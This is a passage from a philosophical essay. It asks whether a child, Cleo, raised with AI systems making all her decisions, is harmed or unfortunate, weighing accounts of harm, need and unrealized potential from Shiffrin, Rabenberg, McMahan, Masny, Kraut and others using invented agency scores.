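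Critics may hope to show first that delegation harms children and then infer that parents should avoid it. Tahzib's *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* discusses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that judgements about harm already depend on judgements about rights and duties. If so, critics cannot establish the harm first. Raz's view is more plausible about harming than about suffering harm. Hanna quotes Bradley's observation that a falling boulder harms a person in the same way whether or not somebody pushed it. Likewise, Cleo's score for agency is 5 regardless of what anyone owed her.

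Custom also can't determine what parents owe their children. If parents owe a child only the upbringing that is normal in their society, Cleo's parents didn't owe her any practice in deciding, because nobody around them gave it to their children. But by the same standard, the first parents to delegate would have harmed their children by doing the same thing, because other children were still learning to choose.

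## Harm as being badly off by a fixed standard

The third reason for thinking Cleo unharmed is that she is healthy and comfortable, so she is not badly off. Comparing her life with her past or with the life she might have led doesn't show whether a score of 5 for agency is too low, so a critic who thinks it is needs another standard.

On the non-comparative account, a person suffers harm if and only if she is badly off by a fixed standard, whatever she had before or might have had. This explains why Unruh's patient who was born in pain suffers harm, since constant pain is bad whatever one compares it with. The account also seems to suit Cleo's case. If her condition is bad in the same way, it doesn't matter that she lost nothing or that nobody can say how she would otherwise have fared. But it is less clear that her condition is bad by a fixed standard, because she feels fine, whereas everyone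 agrees that constant pain is bad.

### A gulf between will and circumstances

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin wanted to explain why harms seem to matter more than missed benefits. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout *Seana Shiffrin, 'Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm'* retells one of her examples. A rich man wants to give away gold bricks but can only drop them from a hot-air balloon, and one breaks a stranger's arm. The stranger gets a brick he would not otherwise have had, but Shiffrin thinks he can still demand damages. A drowning swimmer whose rescuer breaks her arm cannot demand them, because the rescuer prevented a greater harm, whereas the rich man only conferred a benefit. This difference is hard to explain if harm and benefit are just movements down and up a single scale, so Shiffrin holds that harms are conditions of a particular kind.

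*Harm as negative prudential value* quotes Shiffrin's 1999 definition, under which harmful conditions open "a significant chasm or conflict" between a person's will and her experience, her wider life or her circumstances. Shiffrin develops the same idea in *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012), and Rabenberg quotes her as requiring "a substantial clash or a severe gulf" between the condition and the person's will. Chronic pain and imprisonment are both harms on this account.

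This account ties harm to agency more closely than most, yet it seems to imply that Cleo suffers no harm. The AI systems shaped her wishes and her surroundings together, so the two fit each other better than Ada's ever did. A clash is easier to find in Cleo's infancy, when she presumably shouted because a system had put on the shoes she wanted to put on herself. But parents often overrule their children's wishes too, and Rabenberg denies that a child is harmed when a parent orders the child to stop playing in the mud.

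Rabenberg also argues that people can suffer harm without any conflict with their wills. For example, someone might break an unconscious woman's arm and then restore it to its original state. The harm to her might be explained by the fact that she would have objected if she had been able to, but breaking the arm of a man too depressed to object to anything harms him too. Rabenberg's closest case to Cleo's is a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence and average wishes, so she does not mind. He thinks she suffers harm, and not only because of the damage to her brain.

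Whatever limits the genius's and Cleo's abilities also limits their wishes, so their contentment is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. The genius's example shows that someone can be harmed even when her wishes match her circumstances, but it doesn't show that Cleo is harmed, because the genius had unusual intelligence to lose.

Some real people have come to want what seems to harm them. Metz, in *Unlearning Agency*, discusses men in the Heaven's Gate cult who volunteered for castration in keeping with their beliefs. Wieland (2017), in *Agent and Object*, considers people who never developed much agency. In a lightly fictionalized religious community, a prophet decides when and whom girls marry, and women learn that they can enter heaven only if their husbands invite them. The community runs its own schools, so children hear no other views. Wieland stipulates that the women identify with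 this life and have never seen themselves as free. If harm were only a clash with the will, a community that moulded a girl's will completely would harm her less than one that left her some will to resist, which is hard to believe.

Shiffrin's account supports a better reply than the claim that such women would object if they could. She allows that many of a person's preferences can go unfulfilled without harm, so her account must treat the will as a capacity to form aims and act on them, as well as a set of wishes. In her view, ordinary harms impede the exercise of a person's will, and death is the extreme case because it eliminates the possibility of exercising it. Full delegation leaves Cleo alive but almost eliminates that possibility for anything important. There can be a gulf between a person's will and a life it had no part in shaping, even when the two don't clash because the person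 never resists that life.

This reply is ingenious, but Shiffrin's own reservations limit it. She is sympathetic to Joseph Raz's view that harms are impediments to autonomy, but warns that if every obstacle to shaping one's own life counted as a harm, harm would lose its special importance. She allows that a person whose relation to her life is "sufficiently cognizant and integrated" may avoid harm even if she can't replace the parts she did not choose. Cleo's life is certainly integrated. If she knows nothing of how Ada lived, she may not be cognizant enough, since she does not realize that there was an alternative. But if she has heard all about Ada's life and carried on as before, she has a good claim to meet the condition. Shiffrin also describes harmful conditions as foreign to the person, and Cleo's own life is hardly foreign to her. So the reply works best if Cleo is uninformed. Even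 then, it assumes that a will with nothing to do is in a bad condition, and Cleo's defenders will say that it is only idle.

### Below a healthy state

As Shiffrin summarizes it, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's standard counts a state as harmful if it is worse in some respect than life with a "healthy bodily state". Harmful states include pain, disease, deformity and premature death. The standard does not mention the will. On Harman's view, someone who causes such a state does harm, even if the victim is later glad of the result.

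Cleo is healthy, so by this standard she suffers no harm. Shiffrin objects that the standard is too narrow, because many harms do not affect health and because it probably does not capture what is harmful about rape. Harman therefore needs a wider standard, and whether Cleo is harmed depends on what that standard includes.

*More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2024) quotes a list of harms from Harman's later work that includes disability. Cleo could count as disabled, since at thirty she can't weigh two options or foresee the results of choosing either. In 2020, an adult who couldn't manage her money, meals or medical appointments might well have had a court-appointed guardian.

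But how much a disability harms someone can depend on the people around her. Shiffrin mentions Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where both hearing and deaf people used sign language in the nineteenth century. Deafness there might not have been a harm, or might have been a much smaller one. Cleo's society has likewise removed the practical disadvantages of being unable to decide. Her defenders can appeal to this, but not to how common her condition is, because Shiffrin counts ordinary pains as harms although everyone has them.

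The deaf islanders still could not hear music. Shiffrin leaves open whether that is a missing benefit or a serious form of estrangement from the world, which would make it a harm. Cleo still lacks agency after the systems have dealt with every practical problem, and it is equally unclear whether that lack is a missing benefit or a harm.

### Below an acceptable level

Rabenberg sets out a more general version in order to reject it. List the components of well-being, such as friendship, intelligence and bodily health, and give each a threshold of acceptability. A person suffers harm if she falls below the threshold for any of them:

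$$x_i < t_i \quad \text{for at least one component } i$$

Here *x* is how well she fares in a component and *t* is its threshold. In the invented figures used earlier, Cleo scores 80 for comfort and 5 for agency. If the threshold for agency is 20, she is 15 points short and suffers harm. Her comfort can't make up the difference, so the critic no longer has to show that a point of agency is worth more than four sevenths of a point of comfort. But if agency has no threshold of its own, or its threshold is 4, Cleo suffers no harm.

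A single threshold for well-being as a whole would not help the critic. With comfort and agency weighted equally, Cleo's total is 85, so any threshold that counted her as badly off would also count someone with 50 points of comfort and 30 of agency, a total of 80, whose life might be quite ordinary. Shiffrin also objects that a billionaire who breaks a leg might stay above an overall threshold, even though the broken leg is a harm.

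Rabenberg allows the thresholds to vary with a person's stage of life and projects. Some variation seems necessary, since 5 points of agency are plenty for a toddler. But if a threshold can also fall because someone has few projects, Cleo's might be close to zero, and her lack of agency would be acceptable because she has little ambition. Rabenberg also reports Thomas Scanlon's suggestion that people suffer harm when they are worse off in some respect than would be normal, in a normative sense of "normal". This is probably what critics have in mind, but it doesn't specify where the threshold should be.

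Rabenberg's main objections are that people can be harmed and stay above the threshold, and that they can be below it without having been harmed. The genius still has average intelligence after her injury, which is hardly a bad state. Similarly, if Ada had delegated fewer decisions and her agency had fallen from 60 to 25, she would have lost more than half of it but stayed above a threshold of 20.

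The objection about people below the threshold starts with a patient who is 10 units short of an acceptable level in some respect. A doctor's treatment leaves the patient only 5 units short. It would be odd to say that the patient is then harmed. Similarly, suppose a reformer gets the systems to let Cleo choose her own home, and her score for agency rises from 5 to 12. Her new state is still bad, and the reformer brought it about.

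Harman replies that such a benefactor only prevents a worse state and doesn't cause a bad one. Rabenberg answers with a magician who gives a new arm to someone whose arm was recently torn off. The arm hurts when raised and often goes numb. The magician has caused a new, mediocre condition without harming anyone. The reformer has likewise given Cleo a new, very limited power of choice, and nobody would say this harmed her.

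Rabenberg concludes that harm is something that happens to a person, and that we can't identify it just by looking at the state she is in. He may be right about the word "harmed", but that matters less to Cleo's critics, who mainly want to say that she is badly off. If she is, something is wrong with her life whether or not we call it harm. Rabenberg also needs a threshold, because he holds that preventing a benefit harms someone only if it leaves her poorly off.

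### Ill-being and missing goods

Unruh tries to keep what is right in the comparison with the past and in the fixed standard. In the general form of the account, where *W* is a person's welfare, *T* a fixed threshold and *C* a baseline for comparison, she suffers harm if and only if

$$W < T \quad \text{or} \quad W < C$$

Unruh defends a version in which a person suffers harm if and only if she suffers ill-being or has less well-being than before. Well-being consists of the things that make a life go well, and ill-being of the things that make it go badly. The patient born in pain suffers ill-being. A professor who loses a few IQ points but is still very intelligent has less well-being than before.

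Ada's loss of agency can still count as a pro tanto harm here, as it could on the temporal account. Cleo had no such loss, so she is harmed only if something in her life makes it go badly. Her life as a whole goes well, so her lack of agency would have to be bad in itself, as pain is, and not just the absence of a good. A dull afternoon, for example, lacks pleasure but isn't painful. A person whom others control against her will does have something bad in her life, but nobody is forcing Cleo to do anything against her will, so perhaps she merely lacks something good.

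One way to picture the difference is to give agency a neutral point *n*, an amount that makes a life neither better nor worse. A score of *a* then contributes *a* − *n* to a person's welfare. If *n* is 0, Cleo's 5 points are a small good. If *n* is 20, they contribute −15, which is an ill even if her comfort outweighs it. Either way, she has 35 points less than if she had been raised otherwise. So we cannot tell from how much agency she missed whether she suffers ill-being.

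If lacking agency is an ill, extra comfort doesn't simply cancel it, just as the gold brick doesn't cancel the broken arm. Cleo's parents would have to show that delegation spared her something worse. They could point to illnesses the systems caught early, but not to her pleasant evenings. If lacking agency is only the absence of a good, her parents chose one good over another, as parents do when they pay for piano lessons instead of football.

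Unruh's later paper also suggests why people might say that Cleo was harmed even if she only missed a benefit. In one example, a thief steals a birthday present from the post. Strictly speaking, the thief has only prevented a benefit, but this feels like harm because the thief did wrong and because the present already seems to belong to the person it was meant for. People who think Cleo's upbringing harmed her may likewise feel that agency was hers by right. She could then have a serious complaint without being badly off.

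### Where a threshold for agency could come from

Some objective list theories count autonomy among the things that are good for people. This implies that Cleo would be better off with more autonomy, other things equal, but not that 5 points are too few. A list theorist could set the threshold by looking at what agency makes possible. Achievement is on many such lists, and it seems to require pursuing something through one's own decisions. If nobody with fewer than 20 points can achieve anything, a threshold of 20 is no longer arbitrary.

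Cleo's defenders can fairly answer that she then lacks two goods instead of one, and that neither lack is an ill. But this answer becomes less convincing as more goods are missing. If someone had no knowledge, friends or achievements, most people would say his life was going badly, however cheerful he was. Cleo has friends and knows a good deal, so her case is much less clear.

The critic can argue more directly from accounts of need. In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi define an absolute need as one that a being can't give up. For example, a hunger striker can refuse food but can't stop needing it. Meeting such a need is good for a being even if the being doesn't care about it. If Cleo needs agency in this sense, her indifference to it doesn't show that she is unharmed by lacking it.

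McLeod and colleagues think that living things need capacities as well as supplies. They hold that captivity is usually worse for a jaguar than life in the wild because it can't hunt, even though a well-kept jaguar in a zoo probably eats more regularly. On their account, people can harm a creature by causing or prolonging conditions that interfere with its ability to meet its own needs. For human beings, they add the philosopher John Rawls's two "moral powers", which are the capacities to judge what is just and to form one's own conception of a good life. They count preventing the full and informed exercise of these powers as harm.

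Cleo resembles the jaguar in that she is well fed but could not feed herself. Her defenders may point out that hardly anyone in Ada's youth could hunt or grow food either, and nobody thinks supermarkets harmed them. The comparison fails because those people still arranged to meet their needs by earning money and deciding what to buy, while Cleo doesn't arrange anything.

A stronger reply is that the jaguar example persuades largely because readers picture an animal pacing its cage. Captivity is less obviously bad for a jaguar that grew up in a zoo, sleeps well and has never tried to hunt. McLeod and colleagues would say it is still bad, but someone who doubts that Cleo is badly off will probably doubt it about the jaguar too. The moral powers may be a better basis for a threshold. Cleo can presumably recognize an unfair rule and say what makes an evening worthwhile, so she has some of both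 powers. But she has never had to revise her idea of a good life after trying to live by it, so she can hardly have exercised the second power in full.

Other accounts of need help the critic less. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, connects what people need with a minimum quality of life, and philosophers disagree about where that minimum is. Elizabeth Anscombe held that people need whatever flourishing requires, while David Miller, writing about justice, uses the lower standard of a minimally decent life. Colton thinks that in ordinary usage the minimum is roughly a life that is going well. We often ask friends what they need when they tell us they aren't doing well, but not when they say they are. Nobody who asked how Cleo was doing would go on to ask what she needs. Colton's minimum also concerns her life as a whole, so she needs more agency only if her life is going less than well without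 it. If the critic has to know that already, the account of need can't support the threshold.

Colton does allow that danger can create needs. People need seatbelts even on journeys that turn out to be safe, because there was some chance of a crash. A real person raised under full delegation could need agency in the same way, since any real system might fail. This is a good practical reason to teach children to make decisions, but it treats agency as insurance and doesn't apply if the chance of failure is zero.

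### Whether a person's good must be able to engage her

Cleo's defenders have a general objection to any threshold for agency. In the 1980s the philosopher Peter Railton argued that something can be good for a person only if she would find it attractive to some degree, at least if she were rational and aware. Otherwise her good would be alien to her. Philosophers call this the resonance constraint. Suppose a man attends the opera every week, feels nothing, and would still feel nothing however much he learned about it. It seems strange to say that his evenings there are good for him in themselves. Cleo is just as indifferent to agency. Her defenders can extend the constraint to ills and say that something can be bad for a person only if it could trouble her.

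As Railton states the constraint, however, her actual indifference does not settle the matter, because she might feel differently if she were rational and aware. *Harm as negative prudential value* ties harm to what a person disvalues, but its final definition similarly includes anything she would significantly disvalue if she knew about it and could make the relevant judgements. One reason for this clause is an imagined island where people have accepted sexual activity with children for generations, so that even the adults who went through it may see nothing wrong with it. The paper determines what someone would disvalue by imagining the closest possible situation in which she can appreciate her circumstances and is still the same person.

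It is hard to say what Cleo would think in that situation. If she only needs information, Ada could supply it, and Cleo might still not care. If she needs years of practice at making decisions, she would probably come to value making them. But people come to value almost anything they spend years on, and the fact that tuba players value the tuba doesn't show that a life without it is bad. After so much practice she might also be too different from the present Cleo to speak for her.

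The critic can point to the women in Wieland's religious community. If their present attitudes were decisive, the only things wrong with their lives would be the things they minded. Cleo's defenders have a good answer. The women accept their position partly because they believe their husbands control who gets into heaven. If that is false, they lack the awareness Railton requires. Cleo's contentment, by contrast, does not depend on any false belief.

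This answer does not apply to another of Wieland's examples, Virginia Woolf's "Angel in the House". This ideal Victorian woman takes the leg when there is chicken and sits in the draught when there is one. She never has a wish of her own and always sympathizes with the wishes of others. No particular false belief explains why she approves of her life. The philosopher Andrea Westlund, whom Wieland discusses, argues that such a woman is autonomous only if she can answer for her choices when someone challenges them.

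Someone could put the same test to Cleo by asking why she is content to let the systems choose her work. If she can think about the question, take objections seriously and defend her answer, her indifference to agency deserves some respect. But she would then already have a fair amount of agency, and a score of 5 may be too low for her. If she can only repeat what the systems have taught her, her indifference is poor evidence of what could engage her, so the resonance constraint neither rules out agency as part of her good nor gives a reason to include it.

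## Unrealized potential and the standard for judging it

The fourth reason to think Cleo is unharmed is that her condition is normal, since everyone her age lives as she does. Nagel's remark about moles seems to support this, because it implies that blindness wouldn't be a misfortune for people either if they were naturally blind.

Aristotle had already used the mole in *Metaphysics* to distinguish two ways of lacking sight. A blind man lacks something that belongs to his normal nature, whereas a mole lacks sight only by comparison with other animals. The man's blindness, if it is a misfortune, is a deprivation, while the mole's is only an absence. Cleo's defenders think she lacks agency as the mole lacks sight.

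Nagel himself doubts that what is normal determines what counts as a misfortune. He considers whether death is a misfortune even for the old, since most people find Keats's death in his twenties tragic but not Tolstoy's at 82. If people normally lived for a thousand years, dying at 80 would be a tragedy, so perhaps it already is one and is just widespread. Nagel also imagines that everyone will inevitably die after six months of agony. Inevitability would not make the agony any less unpleasant, and he asks why a deprivation should be different.

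One answer is that agony is bad in itself, whereas a lack is bad only by some standard, and normality is an obvious candidate. Nagel also mentions a difference between moles and dying people that favours Cleo's defenders. Dying people know from experience the goods that death takes away, but a mole has never been able to appreciate sight. By that test, Ada is like the dying person and Cleo is like the mole.

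However, moles lack sight because of how they are built, while Cleo depends on the systems because of how people raised her. Suppose a village bandages every newborn's eyes and never takes the bandages off. Nobody there misses sight, and blindness is normal, but it is hardly the villagers' natural condition. Cleo's critics can say the same about her dependence if they can explain what makes a condition natural to someone.

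### McMahan's search for a standard

In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), McMahan tries out several standards to determine whether justice requires special compensation for people born with severe cognitive disabilities. Some of his terms for them would now cause offence, and he later adopted different wording in *Radical Cognitive Limitation*.

He first distinguishes how much well-being an individual has from how well or badly off that individual is, which he calls fortune. A healthy dog has much less well-being than most people but may be flourishing, while a person with as little well-being as the dog would be badly off. Fortune therefore depends on how an individual's well-being compares with a standard.

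Cleo's defenders need to judge her well-being by the simplest standard, the level that is normal for the species. McMahan rejects this standard because human life in general has at times been short and brutal. Nearly everyone alive then was unfortunate, but it is impossible for nearly everyone to be far below normal. So the fact that Cleo's contemporaries live as she does doesn't by itself show that she is well off.

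A more plausible standard is the well-being that the species' characteristic capacities make possible. By this standard, people in brutal times were unfortunate because they had the capacities for much better lives, and a dog isn't unfortunate for being unable to read. McMahan objects with the case of the Superchimp, a chimpanzee genetically engineered to have the mind of a ten-year-old child. After some years, brain damage reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. It isn't unfortunate by the standard of its species, but it has clearly suffered a misfortune.

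McMahan then supposes that Superchimps pass on their intelligence and come to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees. This raises the capacities characteristic of the species, so by this standard the ordinary chimpanzees have become unfortunate, although nothing about them has changed. McMahan finds this absurd. It should be equally absurd to conclude that a fall in what is normal makes Cleo well off.

One could instead compare an individual's well-being with the well-being possible with the best capacities that individual could have been born with. A person with a severe cognitive disability might have been born without it, whereas no dog could have been born with a human mind. But some disabilities have genetic causes so basic that a child without them would have been a different child. The standard would therefore treat two people with similar disabilities differently if those disabilities had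 different kinds of causes. And if genetic engineering could give people much better minds than anyone has now, the standard would imply that everyone alive is unfortunate.

McMahan next considers comparing people's well-being with what their capacities made possible at their peak. The standard fits his example in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell has a stroke that leaves him content but with very little mental life. A stroke that left a much less intelligent man in the same state would be a smaller misfortune, presumably because Russell had more to lose. The standard would also suit Cleo's defenders, since she has never been capable of running her life. But an infant whose brain injury permanently stops its development will always be at its peak too, and most people think that infant has suffered a terrible misfortune.

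The injured infant has lost the potential to develop. McMahan therefore settles on the native potential account, which compares an individual's well-being with the well-being that would have been possible with the highest capacities it achieved or natively had the potential to achieve. He concedes that he can't answer every objection to this account but finds it more plausible than its rivals.

One objection compares two infants. The first has the brain injury, and the second was born with a cognitive disability that limits its development to the same level. The account implies that only the first is unfortunate, which looks arbitrary. McMahan replies that if doctors could help only one, repairing the injured infant's brain would seem more important than enlarging the other's. Many people will not share that intuition, and some parents of disabled children will find it offensive. But Cleo's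 critics don't have to rely on it, because she resembles the injured infant, who had the potential.

### The family compared

Cleo was born with much the same kind of brain as Ada, so nothing innate kept her from learning to run her life. Each generation raised under delegation may expect less of adults than the last, but newborns still have the same potential. On the native potential account, the standard for judging Cleo is therefore the same as it was in Ada's youth.

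Healthy babies also fall far short of what they could become, and it would be absurd to call them all unfortunate. McMahan answers that a baby has not failed to realize its potential, because the time for that has not come. But someone who never gets an education has failed to develop capacities she could have developed, and McMahan counts this as a misfortune. At three, Cleo was still too young to have failed in this way, but at thirty she is more like the person without an education.

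She has missed something by not learning to decide, even if the systems could still teach her whenever she liked. A woman who reaches thirty unable to read has likewise missed something, even if there are evening classes nearby.

McMahan also thinks it worse to lose a capacity than to lose only the potential for it. He therefore gives more weight to a shortfall from what someone has been capable of than to an equal shortfall from what she could have become. He offers no formula, but for agency alone one could write

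$$M = a(K - x) + b(P - x), \quad a > b > 0$$

where *M* is the size of the misfortune, *x* is how much agency a person has now, *K* is the most she has ever had and *P* is the most she could have had. Suppose that *a* is 2, *b* is 1, and all three members of the family could have reached 60.

| | Most agency reached | Most agency possible | Agency now | Misfortune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 60 | 60 | 5 | 165 |
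| Ben | 25 | 60 | 5 | 95 |
| Cleo | 5 | 60 | 5 | 55 |

The figures are invented, but any weights that fit McMahan's view would give the same order. Cleo's misfortune is smaller than Ada's because Cleo lost nothing, but it is still a misfortune.

The table describes the family's condition now. Over whole lives the order could easily be reversed, because Ada ran her own adult life for years and Cleo never will. If everything but agency were equal, someone choosing between the two lives for a child would have good reason to choose Ada's, although Ada ends up with more to regret.

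The native potential account supports Cleo's critics less than the table suggests, because McMahan compares people's well-being as a whole. A hedonist could accept his account and still say that Cleo, who is healthy and enjoys her days, has close to the best life her potential allows. The account determines what to compare her well-being with, but not what it consists of. McMahan does say, however, that exercising a higher capacity is sometimes good in itself.

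Cleo's shortfall is also much smaller than the injured infant's. McMahan counts people as unfortunate only if their well-being is significantly below what it could have been, so Cleo counts as unfortunate only if agency contributes a lot to well-being.

### What counts as native

The objection that troubles McMahan most is that no potential develops without outside help. A healthy infant who grows up in the wild will have stunted mental capacities. But if someone's potential included everything that outsiders could bring about in her, a machine that enlarged brains would give dogs the potential for human intelligence, and every dog would become unfortunate. McMahan wants to count only potential based in an individual's physical constitution.

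The line between awakening a potential and adding one is hard to draw. If eye transplants were routine, people would readily say that someone born with defective eyes had the potential for sight. Giving a brain a chemical it lacks seems to awaken a potential that was already there, while grafting on new tissue seems to add one, but McMahan doubts that the difference is significant. He can't solve the problem and proceeds on the assumption that someone will.

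Cleo's case falls outside the grey area because she needed only practice and adults who let her make mistakes, not a graft or chemical. Masny (2022), in *Wasted Potential*, calls a potential intrinsic if realizing it requires no direct or significant change to the person's constitution. By that definition, Cleo's potential for agency was as intrinsic as her potential to read.

The account implies that if genetic selection one day produced people born without any potential for agency, their dependence on the systems would be no misfortune, any more than blindness is for a mole. Her critics may dislike this, but Masny accepts something similar. He argues that it would be better for a person to be born without a talent she will never use, if her life would otherwise go exactly the same. Removing the talent after birth would not help, because that only affects which of her possible lives she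 leads. So dulling Cleo's mind would not cure her misfortune, but a society could spare later generations from it by breeding the potential out of them. Anyone who finds that worse than leaving things as they are must object to something besides unrealized potential.

### Limits that everyone shares

McMahan himself partly restores the appeal to what is normal. He says he would be better off if he could fly or had a perfect immune system, but he isn't unfortunate, because everyone else has the same limits. If that is right, Cleo's defenders can say that her lack of agency is no misfortune because everyone shares it.

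No human constitution includes the potential to fly, so the native potential account explains why being unable to fly is no misfortune without mentioning other people. The comparison with others matters only for potentials that people have but nobody realizes. For example, people who lived before the invention of writing had brains that could have learned to read, and few of us would call their illiteracy a misfortune. But nobody then could have taught them, whereas some of the people who raised Cleo had run their own lives for decades.

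McMahan also shows that people compare themselves with very different groups. An American in the poorest tenth of the country may feel unfortunate because she compares herself with other Americans, even though she is better off than most people alive. When the singer Michael Jackson was in trouble, people pitied him as if a star were entitled to perfect happiness. The relevant group is usually the one a person identifies with. Cleo presumably identifies with people her own age, so she doesn't feel unfortunate, but she might if she were very close to Ada.

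It would be odd if Cleo became unfortunate by spending more time with her grandmother. McMahan calls these comparison groups essentially arbitrary and thinks they have no bearing on what justice requires. They better explain when people feel unfortunate than when they actually are unfortunate.

His last example seems to fit Cleo's generation closely. If everyone else's mental powers increased overnight, the one person left behind would be unfortunate. She would be lonely and unable to compete, and she would measure herself against the others. But the members of a small colony on a distant planet, with hardly any contact with Earth, would probably not think themselves unfortunate if they learned that everyone on Earth had changed in this way. Cleo's generation is similarly separated from Ada's, by time instead of distance, and its members have one another for company.

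The colonists, however, only miss out on an inexplicable gift. Suppose instead that their soil contains no iodine, and the deficiency stunts every child's mental development. They think nothing of it because they have always been this way. Then a doctor arrives from Earth and explains that their children could have developed like children anywhere else. The colonists would naturally conclude that they had always been unfortunate and hadn't noticed because their neighbours had the same problem. If Cleo's lack of agency resembles the iodine deficiency, it can be a misfortune even though everyone shares it, but if it resembles missing out on the gift, it isn't a misfortune whether or not others share it.

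Other philosophers have criticized the later version of McMahan's theory, the intrinsic potential account. Grau, in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, argues that since McMahan allows some comparisons with others, he should accept the species as a legitimate comparison group. That need not help Cleo's defenders, because the human species includes Ada and everyone before her, most of whom ran at least part of their lives. Smolkin (2018), in *Overall Lifelong Fortune*, argues that the intrinsic potential account has many counterexamples and fails for the same basic reason McMahan gave for rejecting the species standard.

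### One unused potential among many

Even if Cleo has a native potential for agency that was never realized, that may not matter. Everyone leaves most of their potentials unused. Ada might have made a good cellist, diver or judge, and nobody thinks her life went badly because she became none of these.

Masny thinks that unrealized potential makes a life worse. His main example is Sophie Germain, a French mathematician of the early nineteenth century who had close relationships, refined pleasures and important achievements. Her parents discouraged her interest in mathematics, the École Polytechnique did not admit women, and other mathematicians regularly ignored her work. Masny finds her life both uplifting and tragic, which he explains by saying that how good a life is depends on both the person's well-being and how far she realizes her potential. On this view, it doesn't matter that Germain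 could not easily have achieved more in a society so prejudiced against women, or that she may not have known how much she was capable of. The same would apply to Cleo, whose society made any other upbringing unlikely and who has no idea how well she might have run her life.

Masny subtracts something from the value of a life for every potential it leaves unrealized. Fletcher (2024), in *Not Living My Best Life*, illustrates this with invented numbers. If *W* is a person's actual well-being and *P* the most that was possible for her, the value of her life is

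$$V = W - (P - W)$$

Fletcher then imagines Megan, who lived happily before soccer was invented and, without anyone knowing it, could have been the greatest player of all time. Her well-being was 10 and could have been 25, so her life scores −5. Her twin sister, who lacked the talent, also had a well-being of 10 but could have reached only 12, so her life scores 8. Fletcher finds it hard to believe that the sister had the better life. He would say that Megan's life was good but could have been much better, and he thinks the same two judgements explain our mixed feelings about Germain.

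The formula is also harsh on Cleo. With comfort and agency weighted equally, her well-being is 85. If the best life open to her would have scored 180, the value of her life is 85 − 95, or −10, which suggests a life not worth living. Masny accepts that a life with positive well-being can fall below that line if it wastes enough potential, but he offers readers who disagree another formula:

$$V = \frac{W^2}{P}$$

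This gives Cleo about 40, so her unrealized potential makes her life worse but can't make it not worth living. Having unrealized potential doesn't set her apart under either formula, since Masny believes hardly anyone comes close to the best life possible for them, and Ada didn't either.

Defenders of Cleo's upbringing can compare her with Megan. In a world where AI systems make all the decisions, a talent for deciding may be no more useful than a talent for soccer was before the game existed. Critics who reject this comparison have to show that agency differs from an ordinary talent.

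One difference is that Ada left potentials unused largely because she was developing others. She couldn't train as a cellist and also learn her trade, and she decided, at least roughly, which to give up. Nobody has to give up friendship or music to run her own life, because people exercise agency in whatever else they do. In Cleo's case, the systems also chose which of her other potentials to develop. They may have chosen better than she would have, and she may well play the cello beautifully, but she has had no part in choosing what to become.

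### Kraut's developmentalism

Kraut (2007), in *What Is Good and Why*, gives potential a more central place. On his view, which he calls developmentalism, the good of any complex living thing consists in developing and exercising its natural powers. For people these are cognitive, emotional, sensory, social and physical powers, and whatever impedes their development or exercise is bad for the person. This implies that a full human life is good for someone even if it doesn't appeal to her.

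One of Kraut's arguments against defining a person's good by her desires applies well to Cleo. As a review of *What is Good and Why* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, small children want to do things that are not good for them, such as swallowing marbles, and they have no plans or goals that could define their good instead. Parents shape a child's desires for her own good, so there must be some idea of her good that doesn't come from those desires. The AI systems shaped Cleo's desires as parents do, so we can't judge whether they did it well just by asking whether she now has what she wants.

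If deciding how to live is one of people's natural powers, Kraut's view implies that Cleo's upbringing was bad for her in that respect. The harm may have been limited, because her senses, body, emotions, friendships and much of her intellect have developed well, and Kraut gives the different kinds of powers roughly equal weight, according to *The Limits of the Explanatory Power of Developmentalism* (Sobel 2010). Kraut also thinks that people benefit only from what they enjoy, so the nights Ada lay awake worrying about the shop did not in themselves do her any good.

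LeBar, in *Development and Reasons*, objects to treating reason as one power among many. For Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics, practical wisdom directs the development of all the other powers. Human beings can develop well in many ways, and nature does not determine which, so each person has to work out her own. On this ancient view, a good life gets its structure partly from the choices of the person living it. Other people or AI systems can give Cleo pleasures and even talents, but however wisely they choose, they can't give her life that structure.

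The ancient view answers the comparison with soccer better than anything in Kraut. It makes agency part of a good life, so it doesn't matter how skilled the systems are. But a defender of Cleo's upbringing can reasonably ask why a life's structure has to come from the person living it, if the structure is good. The ancient view also seems to imply that many people with severe cognitive disabilities can't live well, because they will never direct their own lives. Someone could combine it with McMahan's account and say that directing one's life is part of living well only for those born with the potential to do so, which would include Cleo.

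Sobel doubts that developmentalism explains much. People have many capacities, including the capacity to destroy things, and Kraut excludes destructive ones mainly because he sees no merit in the idea that exercising them is good for us. Sobel argues that if intuitions about what is good determine which capacities are on the list, the list can't explain those intuitions. In *Perfection and Success*, von Kriegstein (2024) discusses a similar view, that well-being consists of developing and exercising central human capacities. It would be hard to tell which capacities are central. People who already think that running one's own life matters will count it as central, but Cleo's defenders may see no reason to.

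### An open future

Feinberg calls the rights that adults hold in trust for a child her "right to an open future." This idea may seem to make ranking capacities unnecessary, because adults don't have to decide which life is best for a child as long as they leave her free to decide later.

*Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a United States court case about Amish schooling, is a standard test of this right. The court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade and train them in farming and other practical work (Bandman, 2001, *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*). A fifteen-year-old who has left school this way will find it harder to become an engineer. But Amish churches baptize only people old enough to ask for it, so even though this upbringing limits their options considerably, young people still decide for themselves whether to join.

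Cleo's upbringing is almost the reverse. The systems could have prepared her for nearly any occupation, and her schooling was probably better than Ada's. In that sense her future was wide open, but she never acquired the ability to choose among the possibilities, so they were open more to the systems than to her.

The philosopher Claudia Mills argues against the ideal of an open future on the grounds that parents can't keep every option open, because each thing they encourage crowds out others. A child who tries a little of everything may never go far enough into anything to find out what it is worth, while a child raised within a faith or a musical tradition gets something she could not get from a brief sample. Mills is right that a well-raised child doesn't need as many options as possible, and this weakens any complaint that Cleo missed particular careers or places to live.

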